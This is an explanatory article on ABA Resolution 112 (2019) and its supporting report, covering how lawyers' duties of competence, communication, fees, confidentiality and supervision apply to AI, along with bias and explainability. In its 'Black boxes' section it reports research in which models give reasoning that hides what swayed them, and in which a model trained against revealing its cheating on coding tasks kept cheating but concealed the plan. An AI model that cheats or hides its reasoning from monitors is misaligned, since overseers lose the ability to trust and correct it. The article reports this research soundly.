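# ABA Resolution 112 (2019) on the Ethical and Legal Issues of AI in Legal Practice

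## What the resolution says and how the ABA adopted it

Resolution 112 is a one-sentence policy of the American Bar Association (ABA), the national voluntary association of lawyers in the United States, on the use of artificial intelligence in legal work. The association's policy-making body, the House of Delegates, adopted it in San Francisco on August 12, 2019. In it the ABA "urges courts and lawyers to address the emerging ethical and legal issues" that come with using AI "in the practice of law." Three numbered items follow the word "including":

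1. the bias, explainability and transparency of decisions that AI makes automatically
2. use of AI that is "ethical and beneficial"
3. "controls and oversight" for AI and for the vendors that supply it

Bias here means a system's tendency to treat some groups of people worse than others. Explainability is how well someone can give the reasons for a particular output in terms a person can check. Transparency is disclosure of facts about the system, such as its data, design, testing and use. Transparency doesn't guarantee explainability, because a company can disclose its training data and still sell a product whose individual outputs nobody can explain. "Beneficial" allows for the possibility that a lawyer may go wrong by not using AI. The report behind the resolution, which the journalist Bob Ambrogi quoted on the blog LawSites in the week of the vote, refers to the issues involved in "using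 (and not using) AI."

In 2019, lawyers mostly thought of AI as software for searching and sorting. The uses in Ambrogi's summary of the report include legal research, litigation analysis, due diligence reviews and predictive coding, in which software learns to identify documents relevant to a case from lawyers' decisions about a sample.

The ABA asks only that courts and lawyers "address" these issues, and it sets no deadline or method. A court could address bias by writing a rule or by holding a lunchtime seminar. Ambrogi called the resolution "brief and short on details," and Jonathan Goldsmith, a columnist for the Law Gazette in Britain, wrote that the supporting report was the part worth reading.

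### The House and the path of a resolution

The ABA was founded in 1878. The Boston Bar Association's *ABA Annual Meeting Recap* (2017) put its membership at more than 400,000. Much of the ABA's specialist work happens in sections, which are membership groups for particular fields of law, each with a governing council. The Section of Science & Technology Law, or SciTech (below, "the Section"), sponsored Resolution 112.

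The House of Delegates has existed since 1936 and meets every February and August. An older column by the ABA's executive director, the ABA Journal's *Executive Director’s Report*, describes 550 delegates who represent every state bar, the larger local bars, the ABA's own sections and other national legal organizations. The US attorney general automatically has a seat. In 2025, the ABA Journal's *ABA House calls out law firm intimidation, supports the First Amendment* still reported more than 550 delegates.

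A resolution usually starts with a few members of a section, who draft the short text and a separate report giving background and reasons. The section's council decides whether to send both to the House in the section's name. ABA staff then compile the "Resolutions with Reports" for delegates. The American Bar Association's *Policy and Planning Division* (2024) assigns this task to a named administrator. The process takes time, and sponsors who wanted a vote at the next midyear meeting had to submit by November 20, according to the American Bar Association's *Report on the ABA Annual Meeting*, the delegates' record of the August 2019 session.

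At the meeting, a delegate moves the resolution on the sponsor's behalf, others speak or offer amendments, and the House votes. Items that nobody wants to debate can go on a consent calendar, which the House approves in a single motion. The House passed Resolution 112 after a delegate moved it individually, not as part of the consent calendar.

Adoption mainly changes what the ABA may say in its own name. *2023 Midyear Meeting of the ABA House of Delegates*, a Delaware delegate's account, explains that elected officers, staff and volunteer leaders may then argue for the policy before legislators, courts and others. In Congress that means lobbying, and in court it usually means filing a friend-of-the-court brief. Resolution 112 gives lobbyists little to ask for, because it urges courts and lawyers to think about a problem. Many other resolutions at the meeting where it was adopted urged Congress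 or a government agency to take a specific action, such as passing a bill or amending a regulation.

### What binds a lawyer and what does not

Outside the association Resolution 112 binds nobody. A lawyer who ignores it breaks no rule.

The House also votes on the ABA Model Rules of Professional Conduct. In February 2026, for example, it replaced Model Rule 1.14, on clients with diminished capacity (American Bar Association, *2026 Midyear Meeting Daily Journal*, 2026). The Model Rules have more force because states can make them binding on lawyers. Each state decides whether to adopt a rule and in what wording. Some take years and some never do. Nelson and Simek (2020), in *The ABA Tackles Artificial Intelligence and Ethics*, counted 36 states that had taken up the ABA's revised language on technological competence.

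A formal opinion is another kind of document, in which the ABA's ethics committee interprets the Model Rules for a practical situation. The committee issued one in 2024 on generative AI, meaning AI that produces new text or other content. According to a footnote, that opinion is based on the Model Rules as the House has amended them. Formal opinions are advisory, so a state disciplinary authority may find one persuasive or disregard it.

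A lawyer can lose a license for violating the state's own rules. In a typical statement of purpose, the Colorado Judicial Branch (2024) says its rules guide lawyers and provide "a structure for regulating conduct through disciplinary agencies." The rules are not meant to be a basis for civil liability, though a violation may be evidence that a lawyer fell below the applicable standard of conduct.

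Suppose a Denver lawyer uploads a client's confidential file to an AI vendor without asking where the data will go. Any disciplinary charge would rest on Colorado's confidentiality rule. The prosecutor might cite the ABA's formal opinion on reasonable care, but could cite Resolution 112 only to show that the ABA had urged lawyers to pay attention to vendors.

### The Section's part

The Section had given its views on AI to the federal government two months before the House met. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for technical standards, had asked for public comment as it planned federal work on AI standards. The Section replied on June 10 in a submission headed with the name of the American Bar Association (2019) and signed by the Section's chair, William B. Baker.

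The Section told NIST that the American legal profession had not yet established or recommended clear technical standards for AI tools, and that neither the ABA nor any other professional body had set specific requirements for using AI. In the Section's view, lawyers' existing ethical duties already applied, and technical standards would make those duties easier to meet. It firmly favored having industry write the standards, commenting that "The technology and innovation lead must come from industry." The Section wanted voluntary consensus standards, with government as an active participant. It warned NIST against "front-running" that consensus and against positions that could turn into technical mandates for a single solution.

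The same comments make fairly demanding recommendations for AI tools. Tools should keep a secure audit trail of their determinations and identify the sources of their training data. Tools for legal work should also let a human review and correct the output before it becomes final. Resolution 112 contains nothing nearly as specific, even though the Section had specific proposals. The Section left the question of a model standard for courts and lawyers to later study.

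Resolution 112 is plainly ABA policy, but the report that accompanied it almost certainly is not. In a disclaimer at the head of the comments, the Section warned that they should not be read as "representing the policy of the American Bar Association" because neither the House nor the Board of Governors had approved them. ABA policy therefore requires approval by one of those two bodies. The House approved the resolution, but there is little sign that it also approved the report. Patrick Law Group's *The ABA Speaks on AI* noted in the week of the vote that the Section wrote the report, whose purpose was to recommend the resolution to the delegates. The floor amendments in the delegates' record were to the wording of resolutions. In February 2026 the House began to require sponsors to properly check the citations "in resolutions and reports," but that is a condition for submitting a report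 and does not mean the House endorses it.

The adopted sentence is ABA policy, and the report is the Section's explanation of it. This is an inference from House practice and from a disclaimer on a different document, but there is no obvious support for the opposite reading.

The ABA's terminology makes it easy to confuse the resolution with the report. The American Bar Association records the House as approving "Report 108" by consent, where "Report" means the whole agenda item. Commentators have also confused the two. Rourk (2020), in *ABA Resolution*, told Dallas lawyers that the resolution provides a list of questions to ask an AI provider. The adopted sentence contains no questions, so the list must come from the report. Anyone who cites "Resolution 112" for a detailed proposition about confidentiality or bias is probably citing the Section's report.

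It is less certain whether the Section had co-sponsors. The delegates' record lists none, but it lists only one sponsor for nearly every item that year, so this is weak evidence that the Section was the sole sponsor. Later AI resolutions had wider backing. *ABA House adopts 3 guidelines to improve use of artificial intelligence*, in the ABA Journal, lists four co-sponsors for Resolution 604 (2023), including the Section.

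### The vote and the five added words

Richard L. Field of New Jersey moved Resolution 112 for the Section. The American Bar Association record lists one speaker in favor, "Myles Link" of Arizona, probably a misspelling of Myles Lynk, an Arizona law professor. It lists no speaker against and no vote count. Other proposals that week drew more opposition. Delegates split 223 to 223 on whether to give the US Virgin Islands a State Delegate, and they voted 256 to 165 to postpone indefinitely a resolution on the definition of consent in sexual assault cases.

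The record lists the resolution as "adopted as revised." The revision was small. LawSites reported that the Section's original proposal lacked the phrase "in the practice of law."

Those five words narrow the resolution a good deal. Suppose a bank uses a model to decide who gets a loan. The model may be biased, and the bank may be unable to explain a refusal. Both are the sort of problem in item 1, and under the original wording, which covered any use of AI, the ABA would have been urging courts and lawyers to address them. The adopted wording excludes the loan model because a bank that scores borrowers is not practicing law. If a rejected borrower sues, the borrower's lawyer is practicing law, but the model is still excluded because it is the bank's AI. The adopted wording does cover software that the lawyer uses to sort the bank's documents, as well as a law firm's research tool.

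At the same meeting, ABA executive director Jack Rives told delegates that the association had begun using AI to send members information suited to their fields of practice. Although this use of AI serves lawyers, the resolution does not cover it because it is membership marketing rather than legal practice.

The resolution is harder to apply to courts. Judges do not practice law in the ordinary sense, so a strict reader could conclude that the resolution does not cover a risk score a judge consults at sentencing. But the ABA addressed the resolution to "courts and lawyers," and the strict reading would leave courts with little to do. The Section's comments to NIST had also counted tools used in "judicial decision-making" among legal AI tools. The wider reading, which covers judges' use of such tools, is better, though clearer wording would have settled the question.

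LawSites credits the House with adding the words. The House did vote for a text that included them, but the credit implies an amendment from the floor, and the delegates' record suggests there wasn't one. The House amended Resolution 106, about pay for women lawyers, and Resolution 115B, about pay discrimination generally, during debate, and the record lists both as "adopted as amended." Resolution 112 was one of nine resolutions that passed "as revised," and the record shows no successful floor amendment to any of them. The strongest evidence is Resolution 115F, which a delegate tried to amend. The motion failed, but the House still adopted the resolution "as revised," so the revision must have come from somewhere else.

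The House's 2026 journal distinguishes between the same two labels, listing three resolutions as "Adopted As Revised" and one as "Adopted As Amended." Usage in 2019 was not perfectly consistent. Resolution 120, on crimes against the Rohingya, passed "as amended" although the record mentions no amendment. Nelson and Simek call Resolution 112 the "amended resolution as passed," but they were writing for general legal readers and may not have had the House's labels in mind.

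The Section most likely changed its own text before Field moved the resolution. Sponsors often do this to settle an objection before the debate. Neither LawSites nor the delegates' record gives a reason for the change, so it is unknown whether anyone had objected to the broader wording.

### How long the policy lasts

The House reviews old ABA policies, which do not expire on a fixed date. At the August 2019 meeting, it approved two archiving resolutions by consent. Resolution 400A covered certain policies, at least ten years old, on public issues. Resolution 400B covered policies from 1999 that the House had previously considered for archiving and kept. Delegates could remove an item from the list before a deadline. A policy kept at its first review can therefore come up again about a decade later.

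The American Bar Association's *ABA Policy Document Library* describes its contents as "current and active" policies, going back to 1988. Resolution 112 will be ten years old on August 12, 2029. If the practice of reviewing policies at ten years continues, the House of Delegates can then archive the resolution or keep it.

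## How the report applies lawyers' existing duties to AI

The Section's report runs to 15 pages. Cimplifi's *ABA Guidance on the Use of AI* (2023), a guide from a legal services company, says the report contains an introduction, a survey of AI tools, an analysis of lawyers' ethical duties, a discussion of bias, and questions to ask before adopting a tool or hiring a vendor. The report argues that the Model Rules already cover AI, so lawyers can start applying them now.

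Much of the report's wording appeared some months before the House voted, in *Legal Ethics in the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Cerny, Delchin and Nguyen, 2019), which made the same case. Endicott, in *Could It Be Unethical Not To Use AI?*, quotes four passages from the report, and all four match the earlier paper almost word for word. Either the Section drafted from the paper or the same people worked on both. The paper is therefore a good guide to the report's reasoning, but the Section edited the text. Cerny and colleagues told lawyers to be aware that AI may be flawed or biased. The Section, in a sentence that Ambrogi quotes, told "courts and lawyers" to address situations where their own use of AI may be flawed or biased.

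### The tools of 2019

The survey starts with predictive coding, which was already familiar. Courts had accepted computer-assisted review since early 2012, when Judge Andrew Peck ruled on it in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*, according to eDiscovery Today's *Hey Lawyers and Courts, Did You Know the ABA Urges You to* (2020).

Litigation prediction software looks for patterns in public material (past cases, dockets and jury verdicts) and uses them to forecast how a lawyer's case will end. Contract tools pick out termination dates, renewal deadlines and important clauses, such as a promise to cover the other side's losses. Due diligence tools do much the same for the many contracts that lawyers read before a corporate deal. Legal research tools accept questions in ordinary language, and Cerny and colleagues mention one, Ross Intelligence, that could reply with a short memo.

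Detection of wrongdoing differs from the other uses because the software searches a company's own records for code words and signs of poor morale. In a test on the emails of Enron executives, it detected tension among employees that coincided with a questionable business deal. The Section also discussed the possible future use of lie detection in courtrooms. Citing a Daily Mail article, Cerny and colleagues reported that one such system was 92 percent accurate.

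By 2023 Cimplifi considered the survey "rather outdated," which is fair. It omits generative AI, and apart from Ross's memos, the tools it covers search, sort or predict. The analysis of duties has aged better because it depends less on what a particular tool does.

### Competence and communication

An invented example helps show what each duty involves. A company is defending a contract suit, and its lawyers must search 60,000 documents for relevant ones. A reviewer reads 50 an hour, so reading them all would take 1,200 hours. A predictive coding tool would set aside 48,000 as probably irrelevant and leave 12,000 for human review, which would take 240 hours.

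Model Rule 1.1 requires competence, meaning the knowledge, skill, thoroughness and preparation that a matter reasonably needs. Under Comment 8, lawyers should keep up with changes in practice, including "the benefits and risks associated with relevant technology." The Section infers that lawyers should know what AI is available in their field and consider whether it would help the client. Patrick Law Group, summarizing the report, adds that the standard of care did not require using AI in 2019. A lawyer who uses an AI tool must also understand roughly how it produces results, though Cerny and colleagues don't expect anyone to master the technical detail.

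This is the easiest of the Section's inferences to accept, because AI is plainly a relevant technology. In the example, the lawyer has to know that review tools exist and that this one learns from the sample it gets. If the sample is all email, the tool may do badly on spreadsheets or scanned handwriting, and a lawyer who doesn't realize this can't judge the results.

The inference about communication is weaker. Rule 1.4 requires a lawyer to "reasonably consult with the client about the means" of reaching the client's goals. The Section reads this to mean that the lawyer should discuss the decision to use AI and obtain informed consent. Patrick Law Group's summary limits this to cases "where appropriate," while Cerny and colleagues wanted the client's approval before any use of AI. But consulting a client is different from asking permission, and lawyers don't ask permission to use a search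 engine.

JD Supra's *Litigators Weigh Need to Disclose AI Use to Clients* collects the narrower positions state bars have since taken. In Kentucky, a lawyer generally need not disclose routine AI use, with one exception being when the client is charged for it. In Florida, the need for consent depends on the risk and on what the client expects, but a lawyer must seek consent before putting confidential information into an AI tool. Florida's approach seems better than a general rule of consent because it ties the need to ask to the risk to the client. The lawyers in the example would still have to ask, since the tool can't sort the client's documents without receiving them.

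### Fees and the decision not to use AI

Rule 1.5 requires lawyers to charge reasonable fees. The Section reasons, in a passage that Endicott quotes, that failing to use AI that materially reduces costs "arguably could result in a lawyer charging an unreasonable fee."

At a hypothetical rate of $60 an hour, reading all 60,000 documents costs the client $72,000. With the tool, review costs $14,400. If the vendor charges $12,000, the total is $26,400, and the client saves $45,600. A lawyer who uses the tool and bills by the hour must pass on the saving, because nobody worked the other 960 hours. A lawyer who reads every document has worked the hours billed. That fee is still arguably unreasonable, depending largely on what other competent lawyers would have done.

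The Section goes further and suggests that a lawyer may have to discuss a decision *not* to use AI. Accounts differ on how far this duty extends. Patrick Law Group says the lawyer should tell the client whenever available AI goes unused. Nelson and Simek write only that the decision "may also need to be communicated." Cerny and colleagues limit the duty to "certain circumstances" in which AI would benefit the client. The milder version is probably closer to what the Section wrote, given how much text the paper and the report share. *Artificial Intelligence*, a paper from the defense lawyers' organization DRI, also advises lawyers to communicate clearly with clients about the risks of AI's "use (or non-use)."

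There is a decent argument for it, since the client is paying and can't ask about an option that nobody has mentioned. Endicott adds that Rule 1.3 requires promptness, so a lawyer who needs an extension that AI would have made unnecessary may breach that rule too. Endicott also cites Comment 5 to Rule 1.1, which measures competence partly by the methods of competent practitioners. Once most of them use a tool, refusing to use it becomes harder to defend. Endicott's main evidence is a document review in which AI worked ten times as fast as 100 contract attorneys and saved the client $3 million. But that is only one case, and the article first appeared on the blog of Text IQ, a company that sold such software.

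It is unclear where the duty stops. Lawyers leave many products unused in every matter, and listing them all would not help clients. The claim is sensible if it covers only established tools that suit the task and would make a material difference to cost or outcome. The 60,000-document review meets that test, but a 2,000-document review would not, because reading every document takes 40 hours and costs $2,400, far less than the vendor's fee.

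Cerny and colleagues thought lawyers were more likely to use AI too little than to trust it too much. The court filings with fake cases that Cimplifi mentions are evidence of too much trust. Those errors come to light when an opponent or a judge looks up the citation, but a client who pays for 960 unnecessary hours may never find out, so it is hard to tell which mistake is more common.

### Confidentiality

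Rule 1.6 requires lawyers to make "reasonable efforts" to prevent unauthorized disclosure of client information. The Section worries that using AI can mean giving that information to a vendor. Nelson and Simek explain that the lawyer therefore has to find out where the data will be, how safe it is in transmission and who will have access to it.

Cerny and colleagues say lawyers should not use AI unless they are confident that the information will be secure. This is stricter than the rule, which requires reasonable efforts. Many lawyers who comply with the rule could not truthfully say they are confident that their own email is secure.

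Rourk warns that a system using deep learning, in which large neural networks learn from data, could absorb confidential information in a way that is difficult or impossible to undo. Good security doesn't prevent this, so the lawyers in the example should ask, before uploading anything, whether the vendor will use the documents to improve its product for other customers. They could also hold back files that the case doesn't require, such as employees' medical records.

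### Does the duty to supervise cover software?

The Section's argument about supervision is the most ambitious in the report. Set out in steps, it goes like this:

1. Rules 5.1 and 5.3 require lawyers to supervise the lawyers and nonlawyers who help them provide legal services.
2. In 2012 the ABA changed the last word of Rule 5.3's title, so that "Nonlawyer Assistants" became "Nonlawyer Assistance."
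3. The new title made clear that the rule covers nonlawyers "whether human or not."
4. AI that helps with legal work is a nonlawyer in this sense.
5. Lawyers must therefore supervise AI and understand it well enough to do so.

The argument is weak where it infers from the rule's new title that nonlawyers need not be human. The ABA did not change the rule's binding text, and ABA Journal's *Changes to Model Ethics Rules Clarify Lawyers' Obligations When Using Outsourcing* reported at the time that the revisions changed only commentary. The American Bar Association's *Rule 5.3* (2022) still applies to a nonlawyer "employed or retained by or associated with a lawyer," and still requires efforts to ensure that "the person's conduct" meets professional standards. The revisions were about outsourcing, and the House's stated purpose, which the Maryland State Bar Association's *Ethics Hotline & Opinions*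 reproduces, was to give guidance on "retaining lawyers and nonlawyers outside the firm."

The Section made the same argument in its comments to NIST, but the footnotes give it little support. The only official document cited for the change of title is a summary by the Commission on Ethics 20/20, the ABA body that drafted the 2012 revisions. That summary concerns nonlawyers outside the firm and the protection of client information. The phrase "human or not" comes from a law firm's conference paper. The other sources are a continuing-education paper and a law-review note.

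In the same comments, the Section relied on Comment [3] to the rule, which it described as listing "cloud computing" among its examples. The comment doesn't use that term, but the paraphrase is fair. In the version that Massachusetts adopted, in *Rules of Professional Conduct Rule 5.3*, the example is "using an Internet-based service to store client information," and the D.C. Bar has nearly the same phrase. However, storing a file is very different from judging whether it is relevant. Under the comment, lawyers should also consider the nonlawyer's "education, experience and reputation," and the first of these doesn't apply to software.

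Lawyers had argued about this before the ABA adopted the change. In MyShingle's *Proposed ABA Ethics 20/20 Rules Will Require Lawyers to Oversee and Monitor* (2011), the blogger Carolyn Elefant objected that if online storage counted as nonlawyer assistance, the legal research services Lexis and Westlaw must count too. She said lawyers would then have to ask about search algorithms and the training of the people who write case summaries. A later MyShingle post (2011) opposed extending supervision to "passive services" at all.

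Andrew Perlman, the Commission's chief reporter, replied beneath the first post. He wrote that Lexis and Westlaw had outstanding reputations, that nobody would have to vet their staff, and that lawyers already had a duty to rely on accurate, up-to-date sources, whether in print or online. Perlman didn't deny that the comment covered online services, and pointed out that it expressly allowed cloud computing. This gives the Section some support, because the drafters did have automated services in mind. But they expected lawyers to take care in choosing a reliable service, which is much less than supervising software as one would a junior employee.

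Arkansas has since addressed AI more directly. In 2025, its supreme court's *In Re Amendments to the Arkansas Rules of Professional Conduct* changed "Assistants" to "Assistance" in a rule's title and added a paragraph on "non-human assistance," including AI. Lawyers may use such assistance, but its use does not excuse a violation. If the new title already covered software, the extra paragraph added little, though the court may simply have been cautious.

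So the change of title can't support the conclusion alone, but the Section could have reached nearly the same conclusion without claiming that a nonlawyer need not be human. A vendor is an outside provider with human staff, so Comment [3] clearly covers it. Rule 1.1 requires a lawyer to check work before relying on it, whoever or whatever produced it. And if a junior lawyer runs the tool, Rule 5.1 makes a senior lawyer responsible for supervising that junior.

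### Directing and checking a tool

Under the comment to Rule 5.3, lawyers should also give appropriate directions to outside nonlawyers. The Section wrote in the NIST comments that, for AI, lawyers may have to give these directions to "an appropriate human who works for the AI provider." It compared this to a lawyer negotiating changes to a cloud provider's terms of service.

This works for matters within the provider's control, such as how long it keeps the documents. It works less well for a lawyer in a small firm, who has little bargaining power. It doesn't help when the tool wrongly sets aside an important letter, because the provider's employee doesn't know the case. For errors like that, the lawyer has to direct the tool, which in predictive coding means correcting its mistakes in the sample and running it again. Because the tool can't ask about unclear instructions as an employee could,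 the lawyer has to look for errors.

In the example, reading the 12,000 selected documents will identify the irrelevant ones among them, but it won't show whether the tool set aside relevant documents among the other 48,000. To estimate how many there are, the lawyers could read a random sample of 1,500 of the 48,000, which takes 30 hours. If 15 of those, or 1 percent, are relevant, that suggests the tool missed about 480 relevant documents. Allowing for chance in the sample, the true number is probably between about 270 and 790. If the reviewers found 6,000 relevant documents among the 12,000, the tool caught roughly 93 percent of all the relevant documents.

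The lawyers should also read the 15 missed documents to see what they have in common. If 12 of them came from one engineer who used a project nickname, the lawyers can search for the nickname and retrain the tool. Rourk recommends conventional methods as a backup and error check, and a search like this takes little work. Even with the sample, the review takes 270 hours instead of 1,200, not counting the time to train the tool.

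Cerny and colleagues wrote that supervision includes making sure AI's work is "accurate and complete," and the Section repeated the phrase to NIST. No large document review could literally meet that standard, because tired people miss documents too. But Rule 5.3 requires "reasonable efforts," and a lawyer who took the sample, followed up the misses and kept a record of both would have a good argument that they met that requirement.

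## Bias, explainability and the oversight of vendors

A sampling test measures how many mistakes a tool makes, but not whom they harm. The Section's report discusses this as the problem of bias. In a passage that Rourk quotes, the Section worried that AI may "reflect the biases and prejudices of its developers and trainers." Patrick Law Group's summary adds that developers and trainers might also manipulate a system.

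The Section had said more about training data two months earlier, in comments it sent to NIST under the American Bar Association's name. AI tools learn from examples, so biased examples produce a biased tool. The Section recommended diverse development teams and careful review of the data. It also wanted vendors to show that they had checked the data for disparate impact, meaning a worse result for a protected group, regardless of intent.

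Diverse development teams are a weaker remedy for bias than better training data. Rourk describes early facial recognition systems that failed to recognize women and minorities, in some cases even though the development team included both. One cause was that the training set contained only some of the developers' faces, a problem that a better set of faces addresses directly. After San Francisco banned police use of the technology in 2019, at least 16 other municipalities passed similar bans within two years, mainly over perceived bias. By 2024 the technology had improved enough that critics were objecting more on privacy grounds, according to an American Bar Association article (2024).

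Nelson and Simek ask whether AI trained on historical court opinions will reflect the biases of former times. A legal research tool has to reflect them to some extent, because a lawyer challenging an old presumption that young children belong with their mothers needs an accurate description of it. The harm comes when the tool applies the presumption to a question about current law.

### Intent and Rule 8.4(g)

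Nelson and Simek's article on the report gives three examples of bias but does not identify which came from the Section. The first is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. In 2016, trolls fed it racist and homophobic comments, it began producing its own, and Microsoft withdrew it in less than 24 hours. The second is COMPAS, a score that some courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The third is a recruiting tool that Amazon developed in 2014 and abandoned in 2017 because it discriminated against women.

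Rourk noticed that every example of bias in the report involved inadvertent discrimination, though people could also abuse AI on purpose. Tay counts as inadvertent only if judged by Microsoft's intent, since the trolls acted deliberately. Intent may make little difference to the person discriminated against. NIST (2022) warned that bias in technology can cause harm "regardless of intent."

Intent matters more under Model Rule 8.4(g), which the Section's comments and Nelson and Simek's article both connect to AI. The ABA adopted the rule in 2016. It prohibits conduct related to the practice of law that a lawyer "knows or reasonably should know is harassment or discrimination" on any of eleven grounds, such as race, sex, age or disability. Because the rule covers what a lawyer reasonably should know, a lawyer can't avoid it by choosing not to investigate.

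Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon's tool for ranking job applicants was trained on ten years of résumés, mostly from men, and marked down résumés containing the word "women's." A law firm that bought a similar tool today and never compared the scores of men and women would struggle to argue that it couldn't have known about the bias. Under the comments to Rule 8.4, conduct related to the practice of law includes managing a law firm, so the rule covers hiring. Resolution 112 probably doesn't, because hiring isn't itself the practice of law.

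A statistical tilt in a tool's rankings is less clearly "discrimination" under the rule. The official comment's example is harmful words or physical conduct that show bias or prejudice, which seems to describe something one person does to another. But the comment also allows discrimination statutes to guide how the rule is read, and federal employment law can make an employer liable for a neutral practice with a disparate impact. A disciplinary charge is therefore possible, and it would be much stronger against a firm that saw figures showing the tilt and kept using the tool.

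The rule also applies unevenly from state to state. In 2019 the Section counted about 20 states with "some variation" of it, while several others were considering the ABA's broader text. That wording suggests that many of the 20 had narrower versions. A federal judge blocked Pennsylvania's version on free-speech grounds in 2020 and again in 2022, but an appeals court held in 2023 that the lawyer who had sued lacked standing. Even in states without such a rule, the Section wanted AI tools to let lawyers see how bias might harm their clients.

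### COMPAS and the choice between error rates

Whether COMPAS is biased against African Americans is disputed, though Nelson and Simek write that ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, had demonstrated it. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* (2016), by Julia Angwin and colleagues, compared the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 44.9 percent of Black defendants had received a medium or high score, compared with 23.5 percent of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, 28.0 percent of Black defendants and 47.7 percent of white defendants had received a low score.

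Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that a given score meant much the same thing for Black and white defendants. ProPublica's own data support this. Among defendants with medium or high scores, 63 percent of those who were Black and 59 percent of those who were white reoffended.

Both sides had their arithmetic right. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova explained how in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017), using an identity that holds for any group and any score with a cutoff:

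FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

- p is the base rate, the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people labeled high risk who reoffend.
- FNR, the false-negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the score labels low risk.
- FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of people who don't reoffend whom the score labels high risk.

Take two groups of 3,000 people, with a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.35 in both. Only the base rate differs.

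| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| People who reoffend | 1,500 | 1,200 |
| Reoffenders labeled high risk (65 percent) | 975 | 780 |
| Everyone labeled high risk | 1,625 | 1,300 |
| Wrongly labeled high risk | 650 | 520 |
| People who don't reoffend | 1,500 | 1,800 |
| False-positive rate | 43% | 29% |

The label is equally predictive in both groups, but people in group A who would not reoffend are about one and a half times as likely to receive it as those in group B. When base rates differ, no imperfect score can equalize positive predictive value, the false-positive rate and the false-negative rate. Lowering group A's false-positive rate to 29 percent with the same positive predictive value would mean missing 57 percent of its reoffenders instead of 35 percent. If both error rates matched across the groups, a high-risk label would mean a 69 percent chance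 of reoffending in group A and 60 percent in group B.

A court that tries to "address" bias, as Resolution 112 urges, has to decide which inequality to accept. For pretrial detention, there is a good case for equalizing the false-positive rate first, because false positives are people jailed for something they would not have done. But equalizing that rate may require a different cutoff for each race, which would invite a constitutional challenge. The House urged validation of pretrial tools in 2022, according to ABA Journal's *Pretrial risk-assessment tools should only be used if they're transparent and unbiased* (2022). Validating a tool doesn't settle which inequality to accept, because whoever validates the score must first pick a measure.

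The base rate is also questionable. Official records show whom the police caught, so heavier policing of one group raises its apparent rate of reoffending. Experts quoted in an American Bar Association article on AI in the courts found no standards for the factors used in risk scores. They warned that an arrest is not a conviction and that a zip code can stand in for socioeconomic status.

### Black boxes

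According to Patrick Law Group, the Section advised lawyers to avoid "black box" systems and choose explainable ones. Nelson and Simek define a black box as AI whose workings "no one can or will explain." This definition covers two different problems, since some systems can't be explained and others could be, but no one is willing to explain them.

The vendor of COMPAS was unwilling to explain its formula, which it kept as a trade secret. Disclosure would have solved much of the problem. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's supreme court nevertheless allowed judges to consider the score, so long as written warnings accompanied it and it didn't determine the sentence. The Section's preference for explainable systems is easy to follow here because it sacrifices little accuracy. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018) that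 a simple formula using only age and prior convictions predicted about as well as COMPAS.

A language model can be transparent without being explainable. Anyone can download an open-weight model and inspect its billions of numerical parameters, and still not learn why it preferred one precedent to another. The Section had some idea of this difficulty in 2019. In its comments to NIST, it quoted the European right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions, then observed that no proposed technical standard would let a company reasonably comply.

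The reasons that today's models give on request are often a poor guide to how they reached their answers, so they don't solve the problem of explainability as well as they appear to. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic put hints in test questions and examined cases where a hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39 percent of the time. The legal equivalent would be a memo that reaches the partner's preferred conclusion because the partner hinted at it, but justifies it only by citing cases.

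*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues, also at Anthropic, reports that a model's explanation of how it did simple addition did not match its actual computation. To add 36 and 59, the model combined a rough estimate of the total with a separate calculation of the last digit. When asked for its method, it described the standard one of carrying the one.

Training can make a model's written reasoning a less reliable guide to its behavior. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalized a model when its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat on coding tasks. With enough of this training, the model still cheated at a significant rate, but its written reasoning no longer revealed the plan.

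Researchers can also study the computation directly, as Lindsey and colleagues did with the addition problem. They reported that their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even in those cases it captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Read literally, the Section's advice would rule out every generative tool that lawyers use. It would also be hard to reconcile with the Section's own survey of predictive coding, which raised no such objection. eDiscovery Today's *A Blueprint for Success Part 2* reports that many courts distrusted early predictive coding as a black box until the industry developed standards for its use. Lawyers could defend the results by documenting the process and sampling the output, without explaining each decision.

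The Section's comments to NIST contain a better test, that a legal tool should "be able to support its conclusions." A research memo can meet this test even if nobody knows how the model produced it, because a lawyer can read the cited cases and check whether they support the memo's point. That check doesn't work for a sentencing score or a ranking of job applicants, because the person affected needs to know what actually counted against them, not a plausible justification written afterward. The preference for explainable systems should be strong for decisions about people and fairly weak for research.

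*From Process to Evidence* (2026) describes 2026 guidance from a New York State Bar Association committee, which doubted that lawyers can supervise a tool they don't understand. The committee still told lawyers to vet tools for accuracy, security and reliability. This is reasonable for research tools if lawyers test the output as well as talk to the vendor.

### The vendor questions

Grossman and Morrison wrote in *7 Questions Lawyers Should Ask Vendors About Their AI Products*, also from 2019, that "vendors can make assertions with little risk of cross-examination." The Section's report has its own questions for lawyers to ask before they engage a vendor. Patrick Law Group describes the purposes of these questions without quoting them: to learn how the tool works, find sources of bias, judge whether the tool would benefit the client, protect client information, and check the vendor's recordkeeping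 and controls.

The Section's comments to NIST fill in much of the detail. Combining the two gives roughly the following list, though the wording is not the Section's and the report's own questions may differ:

- Function: How does the tool get from input to output, and would it advance this client's objectives?
- Data: How large is the training data, what is in it, who gathered it, and is the source public or private?
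- Bias: How did the vendor check the data for disparate impact? Can the tool display its decisions in aggregate, so that a person can compare groups?
- Accuracy: Can the tool support its conclusions, and can a person correct the work before it becomes final?
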